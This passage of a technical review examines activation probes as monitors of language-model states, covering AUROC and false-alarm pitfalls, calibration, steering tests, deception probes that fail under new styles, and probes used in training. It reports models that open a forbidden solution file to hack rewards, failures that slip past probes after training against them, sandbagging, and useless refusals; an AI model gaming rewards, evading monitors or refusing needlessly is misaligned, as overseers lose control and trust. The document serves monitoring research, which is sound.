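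They then trained classifiers to predict which questions would have steady runs and which would have variable ones, and tested each question with a classifier fitted to the others. They defined the classes in two ways. One compared the steadiest fifth of the questions with the most variable fifth, which would be about 38 questions in total. The other split all the questions at the median.

| Input to the classifier (Llama) | AUROC, middle 60% dropped | AUROC, median split |
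|---|---|---|
| Similarity at every recorded layer | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Principal components at layer 40 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Similarity at layer 40 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Length of the question | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The 0.97 has a 95% interval of 0.90 to 1.00. Mehta and Datta give no interval for the 0.85, but a standard approximation for 47 questions in each class gives roughly 0.77 to 0.93. This range doesn't account for the 0.85 being the best result from five inputs.

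AUROC is expected to drop somewhat when the middle cases are included, even if the classifier is equally good. If a score has a correlation of 0.5 with the variability of the runs and both follow a normal distribution, its AUROC is 0.73 with a median split and about 0.87 without the middle 60%. A median split puts nearly identical questions into opposite classes, so no classifier can separate them reliably. The size of the drop also depends on the model. On Qwen-2.5-72B, similarity at layer 40 scored 0.87 without the middle cases and 0.86 with them. A deployed monitor cannot skip the middle cases, so the median split is closer to its task, but a threshold based on how much variation causes trouble would be better than either.

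The text baselines in this study are harder to interpret than they look in the table. The number of documents the agent had retrieved gave an AUROC of 0.06 with the median split. Reversing its sign would give 0.94, better than any activation feature, but Mehta and Datta don't treat this as a fair comparison because they chose the sign after seeing the labels. The 0.06 may also be an artefact of holding out one case at a time, since the number of documents had a correlation of only 0.04 with variability. Holding out a positive case leaves one fewer positive in the training data, so a classifier with a useless input gives that case a slightly lower score than it gives a held-out negative case, and its AUROC can be near 0.

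Another baseline, the similarity of the text that the agent retrieved in different runs, correlated more strongly with variability than the activations did (−0.63 compared with −0.35). Once Mehta and Datta controlled for the text, the correlation for activations was 0.09, which was not significant. Much of the signal seems to come from runs in which the agent read the same documents, which led to similar activations and similar lengths.

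The label also differs from what the title suggests. Steady runs can be right or wrong, and activations were about as similar for questions the agent consistently got wrong as for those it got right. Mehta and Datta therefore conclude that their measure detects stability and cannot by itself show that the agent committed too soon.

### Counting repeated measurements

Repeated trials of the same prompt can provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Salvi and Wolfson (2026), in *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness*, gave two Llama models 20 emotional and 20 neutral prompts, ran all 40 prompts eight times, and treated the 320 trials for each model as independent. They measured how much the processor slowed itself down to limit heat and power use, but the same statistical problem applies to activations. If trials of the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5,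 320 trials would provide about as much evidence as $320/(1 + 7 \times 0.5) = 71$ independent ones. The reported p-values below 0.001 for the larger model are therefore probably too small. Salvi and Wolfson also acknowledge that the emotional prompts had a more varied vocabulary, a problem that more runs would not remove.

### Rare states and false alarms

Suppose one episode in 10,000 is unusual, and a classifier detects 90% of unusual episodes with a false positive rate of 1%. In a million episodes, it would catch 90 of the 100 unusual ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the other 999,900, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

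In general, if a share $\pi$ of episodes is unusual, the detection rate is $r$ and the false positive rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The false positive rate in this example would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000, for half the alarms to be real. Researchers would need to test a classifier on about 33,000 independent normal episodes without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its rate is that low. Test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative cases are convenient for comparing methods, but they make the share of correct alarms look far higher than it would be in use.

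AUROC is a poor measure of performance at such low false positive rates, because it averages the detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to it. Two classifiers with the same AUROC can therefore detect very different shares of unusual cases at these low rates. For example, a classifier that scores 80% of unusual cases above every normal case and the rest at random has an AUROC of 0.90. A classifier with normally distributed scores in both classes can have the same AUROC.

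| False positive rate | Caught by the first classifier | Caught by the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 30% |
| 0.01% | 80% | 3% |

Only the first would be useful for detecting a rare state. Real results show this difference too. When Tyagi and Heimersheim added extra normal examples to training sets with few positives, AUROC rose slightly more for dishonesty than for spam, but detection at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points for spam and only 3.4 for dishonesty.

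In the example of a million episodes, using the classifier as a first filter leaves 10,089 episodes for a slower check and misses ten of the 100 unusual ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long each check takes and whether the slower check can recognise the unusual state.

### Checking calibration

A classifier is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% really are in the state. To check this, researchers sort held-out cases into groups by predicted probability and compare the average prediction in each group with the observed share of positives. If 200 replies have an average prediction of 0.8 and only 60 of them are loops, the classifier is badly overconfident at that level. The *expected calibration error* averages these gaps:

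$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N}\,\bigl|\,\bar{p}_g - \bar{y}_g\,\bigr|,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of cases in group $g$, $N$ the total, $\bar{p}_g$ the average prediction and $\bar{y}_g$ the share of positives.

Calibration error can be misleading for rare states. If one episode in 10,000 is unusual, a classifier that gives every episode a probability of 0.0001 has a calibration error of zero but detects nothing. It makes more sense to check the highest-scoring cases separately, since those would raise an alarm.

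If only the frequency of the state has changed since training, a constant added to the classifier's log-odds corrects the probabilities:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of positives in training and $\pi'$ the share in use. This correction never changes the ranking, so AUROC stays the same. If the scores themselves have shifted, researchers have to fit a new curve from scores to probabilities using labelled cases from the new setting. Tsatsos's classifiers show how far scores can shift. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

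### Steering and removal

A classifier can pass all the tests described so far by detecting a side effect of the state. To find out whether the detected direction influences behaviour, researchers have to change the activations along that direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Let $v$ be the direction, scaled to length 1, and $h$ an activation vector. Steering, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, tests whether more of the direction brings on the behaviour. *Removal* tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The simplest version deletes the component of $h$ along $v$, but zero may itself be an abnormal value. A gentler version sets the component to its average $m$ in the reference set:

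$$h \leftarrow h - (v^\top h - m)\,v.$$

Before running the test, researchers should write down which behaviour they expect to change, in which direction and by roughly how much. They should also write down what should stay the same. For the looping chatbot, they might predict that removing the copying-minus-request direction during exchange 41 will reduce repetition and unanswered questions, and that the chatbot will still repeat a chorus when asked. Without a written prediction, almost any change in a 21-symptom profile can look like a success. The people who score the outputs should not know which ones come from steered runs.

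Strong steering in any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers have to compare the detected direction's effect with the effects of other directions of equal size. With 99 random directions, the detected direction has to have a larger effect than all of them to reach $p = 0.01$. Random directions are a weak control, however, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with any given direction, so it may barely affect anything the model uses. A stricter control uses directions fitted in the same way to unrelated labels. Tsatsos built 38 of these for a different purpose, including one for each of the 35 ways to divide his eight prompt groups into two sets of four. *Qwen-Scope* included a control of this kind, subtracting the direction for an unrelated language.

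Mehta and Datta tried steering on five questions. They added a direction that separated steady, accurate questions from more variable ones, which should have made the agent's runs more uniform. Variability fell on two questions, from 0.31 to 0.18 and from 0.27 to 0.12. On the other three it stayed the same or rose slightly, and steering sometimes disrupted the reasoning. They report no comparison with other directions and don't claim that steering is a reliable method of control. A closely related direction in the study was almost parallel to the difference between easy and hard questions (cosine similarity 0.95), so steering may have changed something related to difficulty rather than steadiness.

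A successful steering test shows that the direction can produce the behaviour in that model, at that layer and strength. The state may still arise differently without intervention, particularly if the steering pushed activations beyond their normal range. If removing the direction reduces naturally occurring failures, that is better evidence that it contributes to them, provided that the stricter controls have less effect and the model keeps its other abilities. Neither result shows that the direction is the only cause, or that the researchers named it correctly.

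If both tests fail, the classifier may still be a good detector, because activations can track a state without causing it. The best direction for detecting a state can be a poor one for inducing it, so researchers should repeat the tests with the difference between the class means before concluding that the activations at that layer have no influence. Even then, removal can fail because later layers recompute the same information from other parts of the residual stream.

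## When the classifier meets new conditions

A classifier can pass all of these tests and still fail later in deployment. The test data came from one collection effort and one version of a model, and a deployed classifier soon encounters cases that differ from them. This difference, called a *distribution shift*, can cause errors for several reasons. The classifier may rely on a style, topic or length that accompanied the state in the training data but does not in deployment. The state may arise in a setting that the training data did not cover. Or the developer may have updated the model, so that the same text now produces different activations.

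Suppose a state raises one feature by 1 standard deviation. In the training data, the state also comes with a change of tone, which raises a second, independent feature by 3 standard deviations. The best weights are 1 and 3, and they give an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out cases from the same source. The same weights give 0.59 in a new setting where tone is unrelated to the state, and 0.04 where the link with tone is reversed. A classifier using only the first feature would score 0.76 in all three settings, but anyone choosing between the two classifiers on the held-out data would reject it.

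A shift can also make the threshold inaccurate without changing the AUROC. If a new system prompt raises the tone feature by 1 in every reply, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate flags about 8% of normal replies.

### Deception probes in a new style

Published deception probes often have AUROCs above 0.96 on data like their training data. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) examined how well such probes work under new conditions, using four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The main data set used 1,000 factual questions, with one system prompt asking for honest answers and another for false ones. Kumar fitted a logistic regression to the activations at the last token of each reply, then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as pirate, academic or sarcastic.

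| Average AUROC | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original style | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Eight new styles | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

On the largest model, each of the eight styles reduced the probe's performance to roughly chance. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the surface cues the probe had learned.

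Kumar then added replies in four of the styles to the training data for the 4B and 27B models and tested the new probes on the other four.

| Average AUROC on the four unseen styles | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral training data, first experiment | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Neutral training data, second experiment | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Neutral data plus four other styles | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The varied data account for only about 0.06 of the recovery to 0.98. For the 27B model, Kumar attributes the difference between the first two rows to a change of layer, from 27 to 34, but gives no explanation for the similar difference in the 4B model. Neutral data could not have shown which layer to prefer, because the probe was almost perfect at both. When Kumar resampled the data, the best layer for the 27B model ranged from 9 to 61. The choice of layer may therefore matter as much as the choice of training data,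 and choosing the layer well requires shifted data.

It is also unclear whether these probes detect deception at all. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model may have answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probes for the 4B and 27B models detected these examples as reliably as actual lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. Like Bajwa and Poesio's deception classifier, the probes may be detecting the instruction to deceive, so a model that lies without being told to might not trigger them.

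### Four accounts of how deception is encoded

Kumar used the same models to test four hypotheses about what a deception probe finds.

| Hypothesis | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One direction represents all deception | Rejected |
| Deception occupies a small set of directions | Weakly supported |
| Deception occupies a cone, so that a direction counts but its opposite does not | Inconclusive |
| The probe measures the model's uncertainty about the next token | Rejected |

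There is good evidence against the uncertainty hypothesis. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the correlation between the probe's score and this uncertainty never exceeded 0.454 in absolute value, and removing the uncertainty from the activations lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

The evidence against using a single direction for detection is mixed. Kumar found that the first principal component alone gave an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, while five components gave 0.91 to 0.99. But the first component is not necessarily the best single direction for detection. The full logistic regression also scores replies along one direction, and its AUROC was at least 0.998.

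Kumar searched for a small set of directions in the differences between deceptive and honest activations, and found no significant components. The test compared these differences with copies in which randomly chosen differences had their signs flipped. Flipping a vector's sign does not change how much it adds to the variance along any direction, so the test could hardly have found any significant components.

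Transfer between data sets is more informative. Besides the factual questions, Kumar used role-play that called for deception and MASK, a data set in which the model's answer contradicts researchers' earlier estimate of what it believes.

| Training data → test data | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions → MASK | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Role-play → MASK | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Role-play → factual questions | 0.87 | 0.77 |
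| MASK → factual questions | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Several of these AUROCs are far below 0.5, as in the example where the link with tone was reversed. A probe with an AUROC of 0.15 has found something related to the label, but the relationship is reversed in the new data. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) also notes that a near-perfect probe can fall below chance elsewhere. Refitting Kumar's probes at the layer that worked best for the new data did not improve average transfer in the two largest models.

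### Choosing components that carry over

If a probe fails on new data because it relies on the wrong directions, one remedy is to restrict the directions it can use. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-play and tested it on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and on two sets of replies about insider trading, called Report and Confirm.

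They projected the role-play activations onto their first 100 principal components. They then selected a subset by adding components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the target set. They still trained the probe's weights only on the role-play activations.

| How the probe was trained | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
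| On role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| On role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| On role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| On the target set, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

When restricted to about 15 well-chosen components, the role-play probe nearly matched a probe trained on the target set. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but the original probe had weighted it badly. On the Confirm set, the unrestricted probe scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

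But anyone with enough target labels to choose the components could train a probe on the target directly, so Yoo and Skapars looked for ways to choose components without those labels. Choosing the components with the most variance worked only on Confirm. Choosing those with the largest weights in the role-play probe did no better than using all the activations, because the probe gave the most weight to cues specific to role-play.

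Even ranking components by their weights in a probe trained on the target set gave a below-chance result on sandbagging. This can happen because the final weights come from role-play. A component that separates honest from deceptive replies very well in both settings can still worsen the result if it points in opposite directions in the two. Researchers need components whose direction and relative importance stay the same, but they cannot identify these from role-play data.

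The best method without target labels used a language model as a judge. For each component, the judge read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values, described the difference, and rated how well it would generalise. Nineteen components got the top rating twice. Using these closed 78% of the gap on the insider trading report but only 25% on sandbagging, so the judge recognised some general contrasts but missed much of what mattered for a less similar task. Yoo and Skapars tested one model and one training set, and did not steer or remove the chosen components to see what they do.

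### Narrow data or no single state

These failures could mean that the training data were too narrow for the probe to find a general deception state, or that no such state exists and each kind of deception needs its own detector.

The first reading explains the style results well, since adding other styles helped with styles the probe had never seen. It also fits Yoo and Skapars's finding that weights learned from role-play can work elsewhere. However, Kumar varied only the style and kept the kind of deception the same, so the recovery to 0.98 is little evidence about whether one probe could detect several kinds.

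Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue for the second reading in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. A universal probe improved the AUROC by 0.032 over their baseline, while choosing a suitable probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because they picked the best probes after seeing the results, but tests on synthetic data suggested that such gains are possible when the type of deception is known beforehand. The choice of instructions used to create the training data accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. This also supports the first reading, because it shows how much a probe depends on how its examples were produced.

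Kumar's transfer failures are also inconclusive. The factual questions are labelled by instruction and the MASK examples by whether they contradict the model's estimated belief, so a probe could fail to transfer because the labels mean different things. Yoo and Skapars's results suggest some overlap, but only five components were selected for more than one target.

A better test would train on many kinds of deception and leave one kind out entirely. If performance on the missing kind keeps rising as researchers add others, narrow data were the problem. If it levels off well below a probe trained on that kind, separate detectors are the better bet. For now, it is safer to assume that a deception probe covers only the kinds of deception on which someone has tested it. (A single behaviour can also have several internal causes, which would limit even a specialised probe.)

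### After a model update

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a fixed probe may no longer point along the difference it was fitted to detect. If activations vary equally in every direction, rotating that difference by $\theta$ multiplies the separation between the classes along the probe by $\cos\theta$. A separation of 3 standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.98. A rotation of 60 degrees reduces the separation to 1.5 standard deviations and the AUROC to 0.86.

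Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the angle alone is a poor predictor of whether a probe will transfer. Tsatsos took four base models' probes for harmful requests and applied them unchanged to successors of those models. The probes still worked on the distilled versions, which had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, even though the representations had rotated.

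Some model updates damage probes more than others. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B to refuse harmful requests lowered the AUROC of standard probes by 0.08 to 0.10, while storing the weights at reduced precision caused no comparable drop. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), fitting a new probe to the updated activations recovered most of the lost performance, because the signal was usually still present but in a different part of the activation space. The loss also depended on the subject of the fine-tuning. Probes for private information, for example, lost the most performance when the model was fine-tuned on privacy.

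Some probes keep working after much larger changes. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) fitted probes to early training checkpoints of Apertus-8B to predict whether the model would do a task correctly. The probes still had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.77 on later checkpoints, though a detector at that level would raise many false alarms.

After each model update, developers can check a probe on labelled texts that they did not use to fit it. They run the texts through the new model and score the activations with the old probe. They then fit a new probe to part of the set and test it on the rest.

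| Old probe | New probe | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The signal is still where it was | Check the threshold |
| Fails | Works | The signal has moved | Replace the probe and set a new threshold |
| Fails | Fails | A linear probe cannot read the signal at this layer | Try other layers or a nonlinear classifier |

After a model update, the check of the classifier should include newly labeled replies from the updated model as well as saved texts, because the updated model may write different replies and fail in different ways. Checking the threshold takes less work. Developers can score a few thousand ordinary replies from the new model and see whether the share flagged is still close to the intended rate.

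### When the probe becomes part of training

A model update poses a harder problem when the probe has influenced it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used probe scores to discourage unwanted behaviour during training. They work at Goodfire, which rents its interpretability tools to other AI developers, according to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*.

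In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to combine numbers to reach a target. A file contained the target, but the instructions told the model not to open it. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct solutions, increased the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then changed the reward for attempt $i$ from $r_i$ to

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_g s_i,$$

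where $s_i$ is the highest probe score during the attempt, standardised against the other attempts at the same problem, and $\lambda_g$ sets the size of the penalty. Opening the file nearly stopped, and the share of problems solved without it rose to 96–98%. The effect carried over to chess puzzles that were not part of training. Models trained with the penalty opened a forbidden solution file in at most 0.4% of puzzles, compared with 99% for the model trained without it.

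Fel and colleagues then tested whether the original probe still worked. They compared training in which the score affected only the reward with training that could also change the scored activations directly. A similar experiment used training to discourage harmful answers in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The file results below are balanced accuracies, and the harmfulness results are AUROCs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

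| Probe | Opening the file | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before training | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Original, after training with the score only as a reward | 0.87–0.90 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Original, after training that changed the scored activations directly | 0.57 | 0.58–0.64 |
| New linear probe, after training that changed the scored activations directly | 0.97–0.98 | 0.84–0.86 |

The original probe remained fairly reliable in these runs when its score was used only as a reward. When the probe failed, the model still represented the distinction, and a new linear probe could detect it. A shift in the representation did not by itself predict failure. In one 7B run, the average difference between harmful and safe activations rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84.

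These tests give limited evidence about the trained model's own behaviour. For the file experiment, Fel and colleagues ran attempts written by the original model through the trained one. The probe could still recognise the old way of opening the file, but the trained model almost never opened it that way itself, so there was little opportunity to test the probe on the trained model's remaining failures.

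When training rewards low probe scores, the failures that remain may be the ones the probe misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies involve cheating and a probe catches 90 of them. If training eliminates those 90 and leaves the other ten, the probe's detection rate falls from 90% to zero, although neither the probe nor the activations for any given text have changed. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour after training.

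Fel and colleagues saw a related problem in longer runs on harmfulness. Even when a frozen copy of the original model supplied the scores, the answers eventually turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals. These correctly scored low on harmfulness but were useless to the person asking.

Results from other studies are mixed. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* reports that a probe used to reduce hallucinations could still monitor them afterwards. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a fixed probe stopped working after the model was trained against it, but when the probe was updated throughout training, a newly fitted probe could still detect harmfulness. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that an ordinary reward penalty was enough to make activations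 drift away from a probe. More generally, people can shape inputs or training so that a classifier misses the state it is supposed to detect.

Fel and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for frontier models, which Booth puts at roughly 300 times the size of the models they tested. Developers who use a probe in training should at least keep a second classifier out of training, along with behavioural tests that don't depend on the probe or the classifier. Fitting a new probe after training works only if they can label new cases, and cases of strategic deception are hard to label.

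## When internal features and behaviour do not correspond

Fitting a new probe restores lost accuracy only if activations still relate to behaviour in the way the method assumes. A linear probe assumes that a state has its own direction, and a lesion study assumes that damage removes only one function. Brain researchers argued over several such assumptions long before large language models existed. Researchers can test them more directly in neural networks, where they can record and change any activation.

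### A stable direction or region

A linear probe is reliable only if some direction $w$ and threshold $\tau$ satisfy $w^\top x > \tau$ exactly when the model is in the state, regardless of topic or conversation length. Mahalanobis distance has the looser requirement that normal activations fill a compact region and unusual ones fall outside it.

*Superposition* means that a direction rarely belongs to one feature alone. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, restate this hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022, roughly as

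$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i, \qquad |v_i^\top v_j| \le \delta \ \text{ for } i \ne j.$$

Here a feature is a property that the network represents, $f_i$ is its strength, $v_i$ is its direction (scaled to length 1), and $\delta$ is a small number. There are many more features than dimensions, but few are active at once. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, only 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular, so a network can represent extra features with slight interference between them.

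The interference is usually harmless. If 100 features are active at strength 1, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.016 or −0.016 with the probe's direction, the errors mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.16. But if a new kind of text activates 100 features whose similarities are all positive, the score rises by 1.6, which is more than the state itself would add at strength 1.

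Some features take more than one direction to represent. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles. Interventions showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday.

When a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, both linear classifiers and detectors based on Mahalanobis distance have trouble. No straight boundary separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, because the two groups alternate around the circle. The average of all seven days is the centre, which represents no day but has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, so the detector rates it as the most typical point. Engels and colleagues point out that the circle lies in a flat plane. A classifier can therefore avoid these problems by using both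 dimensions of the plane and a curved boundary.

Representations can also curve without closing into a circle. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) shows such shapes for colours, years and dates. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) shows that steering that ignores the curve can distort a model's predictions. It started with activations from which a model predicted numbers spread around 300, with a standard deviation of 100, and moved them in a straight line towards those for numbers around 700. When the predictions centred on 500, they were spread much more widely than they should have been. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), steering along the curve changed the predictions smoothly. A state can therefore occupy a well-defined region even if no straight line leads there. *Language Model Activations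 Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) also favours regions over lines, describing natural activations as sitting in basins that correct small disturbances, though it calls its own work largely exploratory.

The evidence against stability is a more serious problem for monitoring. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. To keep the probe from simply learning which answer the model would give, they included training examples from an "opposite day" on which the model was supposed to answer everything wrongly. They then replayed existing conversations to the model, including one in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness and another in which a chatbot talked about chakras and ended by describing itself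 as a god.

The probe still separated true from false answers on general questions, but it scored false answers as more factual than true ones on questions about the subject of the conversation. A developer who checked the probe mid-conversation with general-knowledge questions would have missed this reversal.

The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, while accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model was playing a role. In a scripted debate where the model argued both sides, the representation flipped back and forth, but a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun changed it very little. If so, the direction may be stable but represent what the current role would assert rather than factuality. A lie detector built on it would still fail in conversations where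 a model has begun to assert falsehoods. The study covers only a few conversations, and the effect was weaker in the 12B model and slight in the 4B model.

### Information that the model does not use

Researchers who use a successful probe to explain behaviour must assume that the network uses the information the probe detects. A monitor does not need this assumption as long as the probe's output remains correlated with behaviour.

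*Amnesic probing* tests whether a model uses information found in its activations by deleting that information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) applied it to BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as whether a word begins a phrase, and removed the classifier's direction from every activation vector. They repeated this with new classifiers trained on what was left, until no linear classifier could do better than guessing the most common label. If the model needs the property, its word predictions should get worse. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions.

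| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

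The probe detected the start of a phrase well above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. BERT may have finished using it in earlier layers. The result also depends on the task. BERT could see the words in this test, but when it had to guess hidden words, removing the information about phrase starts lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than removing information at random did.

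Deleting the directions a probe uses to detect a property may also remove other features. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can put weight on other features even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. The proof applies to classifiers that maximise the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on perfectly separable data if it is trained for long enough without a penalty on large weights.

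Suppose that in the examples nearest the boundary, the concept feature is 1 or −1 and an unrelated feature has the same value. In the other examples, the concept feature is 3 or −3 and the unrelated feature is 1 or −1, with the opposite sign. The concept feature classifies every example correctly by itself, with a margin of 1. Weighting both features equally raises the margin to 1.41, so training that maximises the margin selects the mixture. Deleting the mixed direction then damages the unrelated feature and leaves part of the concept feature in place.

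A fall in performance after deletion could therefore come from the loss of something else. Deleting random directions does not control for this, because they are unlikely to include the correlated feature. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the later layers. This restored most of the lost performance, but, as they acknowledge, it cannot rule out that the deletion also removed unrelated information. A null result is safer to interpret, because if deleting a property along with other information changes nothing, the later layers probably did not depend on any of that information in a linear form.

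Removing neurons may have a large and specific effect that has nothing to do with the content of the input. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so they seem to supply a constant input that later layers rely on. Removal tests should therefore include replacing the neurons' values with those from other normal inputs.

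### Several internal causes of one behaviour

A classifier trained on induced failures works on natural ones only if both have the same internal cause. Repetition is evidence against this assumption, because different mechanisms produce it. Labelling a model's condition by its behaviour works only if internal faults affect that behaviour.

Yavuz found several causes of the same wrong answer inside one model. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered two-step questions. The answer to one question was Scar, but reaching it first required identifying Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying the activations of 12 chosen neurons from the simpler question about the main character usually made the model prefer the wrong answer, "Simba".

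Testing all 4,096 subsets of each group showed that a few neurons were often enough to change the model's preferred answer. The full group changed it in 28 combinations of model and question, and in 17 of these, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change it alone. A classifier that relied on one subset could miss the same error when the other subset caused it. However, some of the effect was general disruption, because activations from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably.

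Compensation causes the opposite mismatch, in which a large internal change has little effect on behaviour. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with that layer's output on other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the correct answer, and some late feedforward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but incomplete compensation for many attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

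The best-documented mismatch between internal features and behaviour is in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", and three attention heads normally contribute much of that prediction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's margin in favour of "Mary" is 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. A researcher who labelled the damaged model by its answers would therefore mislabel it as undamaged.

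Backups are hard to find in advance. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same measurements in the intact model as a component that does nothing, so nothing in data from intact models would lead a classifier to give the backup any weight. They found the eight backups by removing each candidate with the three main heads in place and again without them, then ranking candidates by how much their effect grew. The ranking had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

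However, what looks like a reaction to damage may be ordinary operation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gave four models true and false statements to judge. In each model, one or two core neurons carried about half of the verdict. The researchers varied the strength $\lambda$ of the signal in these neurons, where 1 is normal, 0 means no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. They found that the contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict approximately follows a straight line:

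$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −2. The component contributes −1.5 in normal operation, opposing the verdict, and 0.5 when the signal is gone. An experimenter who measured only those two points would think the component had begun supporting the verdict in response to the loss, although it had followed the same rule throughout.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. If this holds more widely, researchers could predict compensation from small disturbances instead of damaging a model in every possible way. But Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood,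 and the linear relationship holds only within the signal's normal range.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more heads were removed, the backup response increased and the suppression by other heads faded, which fits a gradual release from suppression. But cutting only the direct input from the removed heads to the backups did not reproduce the response, so a full explanation would also have to include indirect routes.

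### Several explanations that fit equally well

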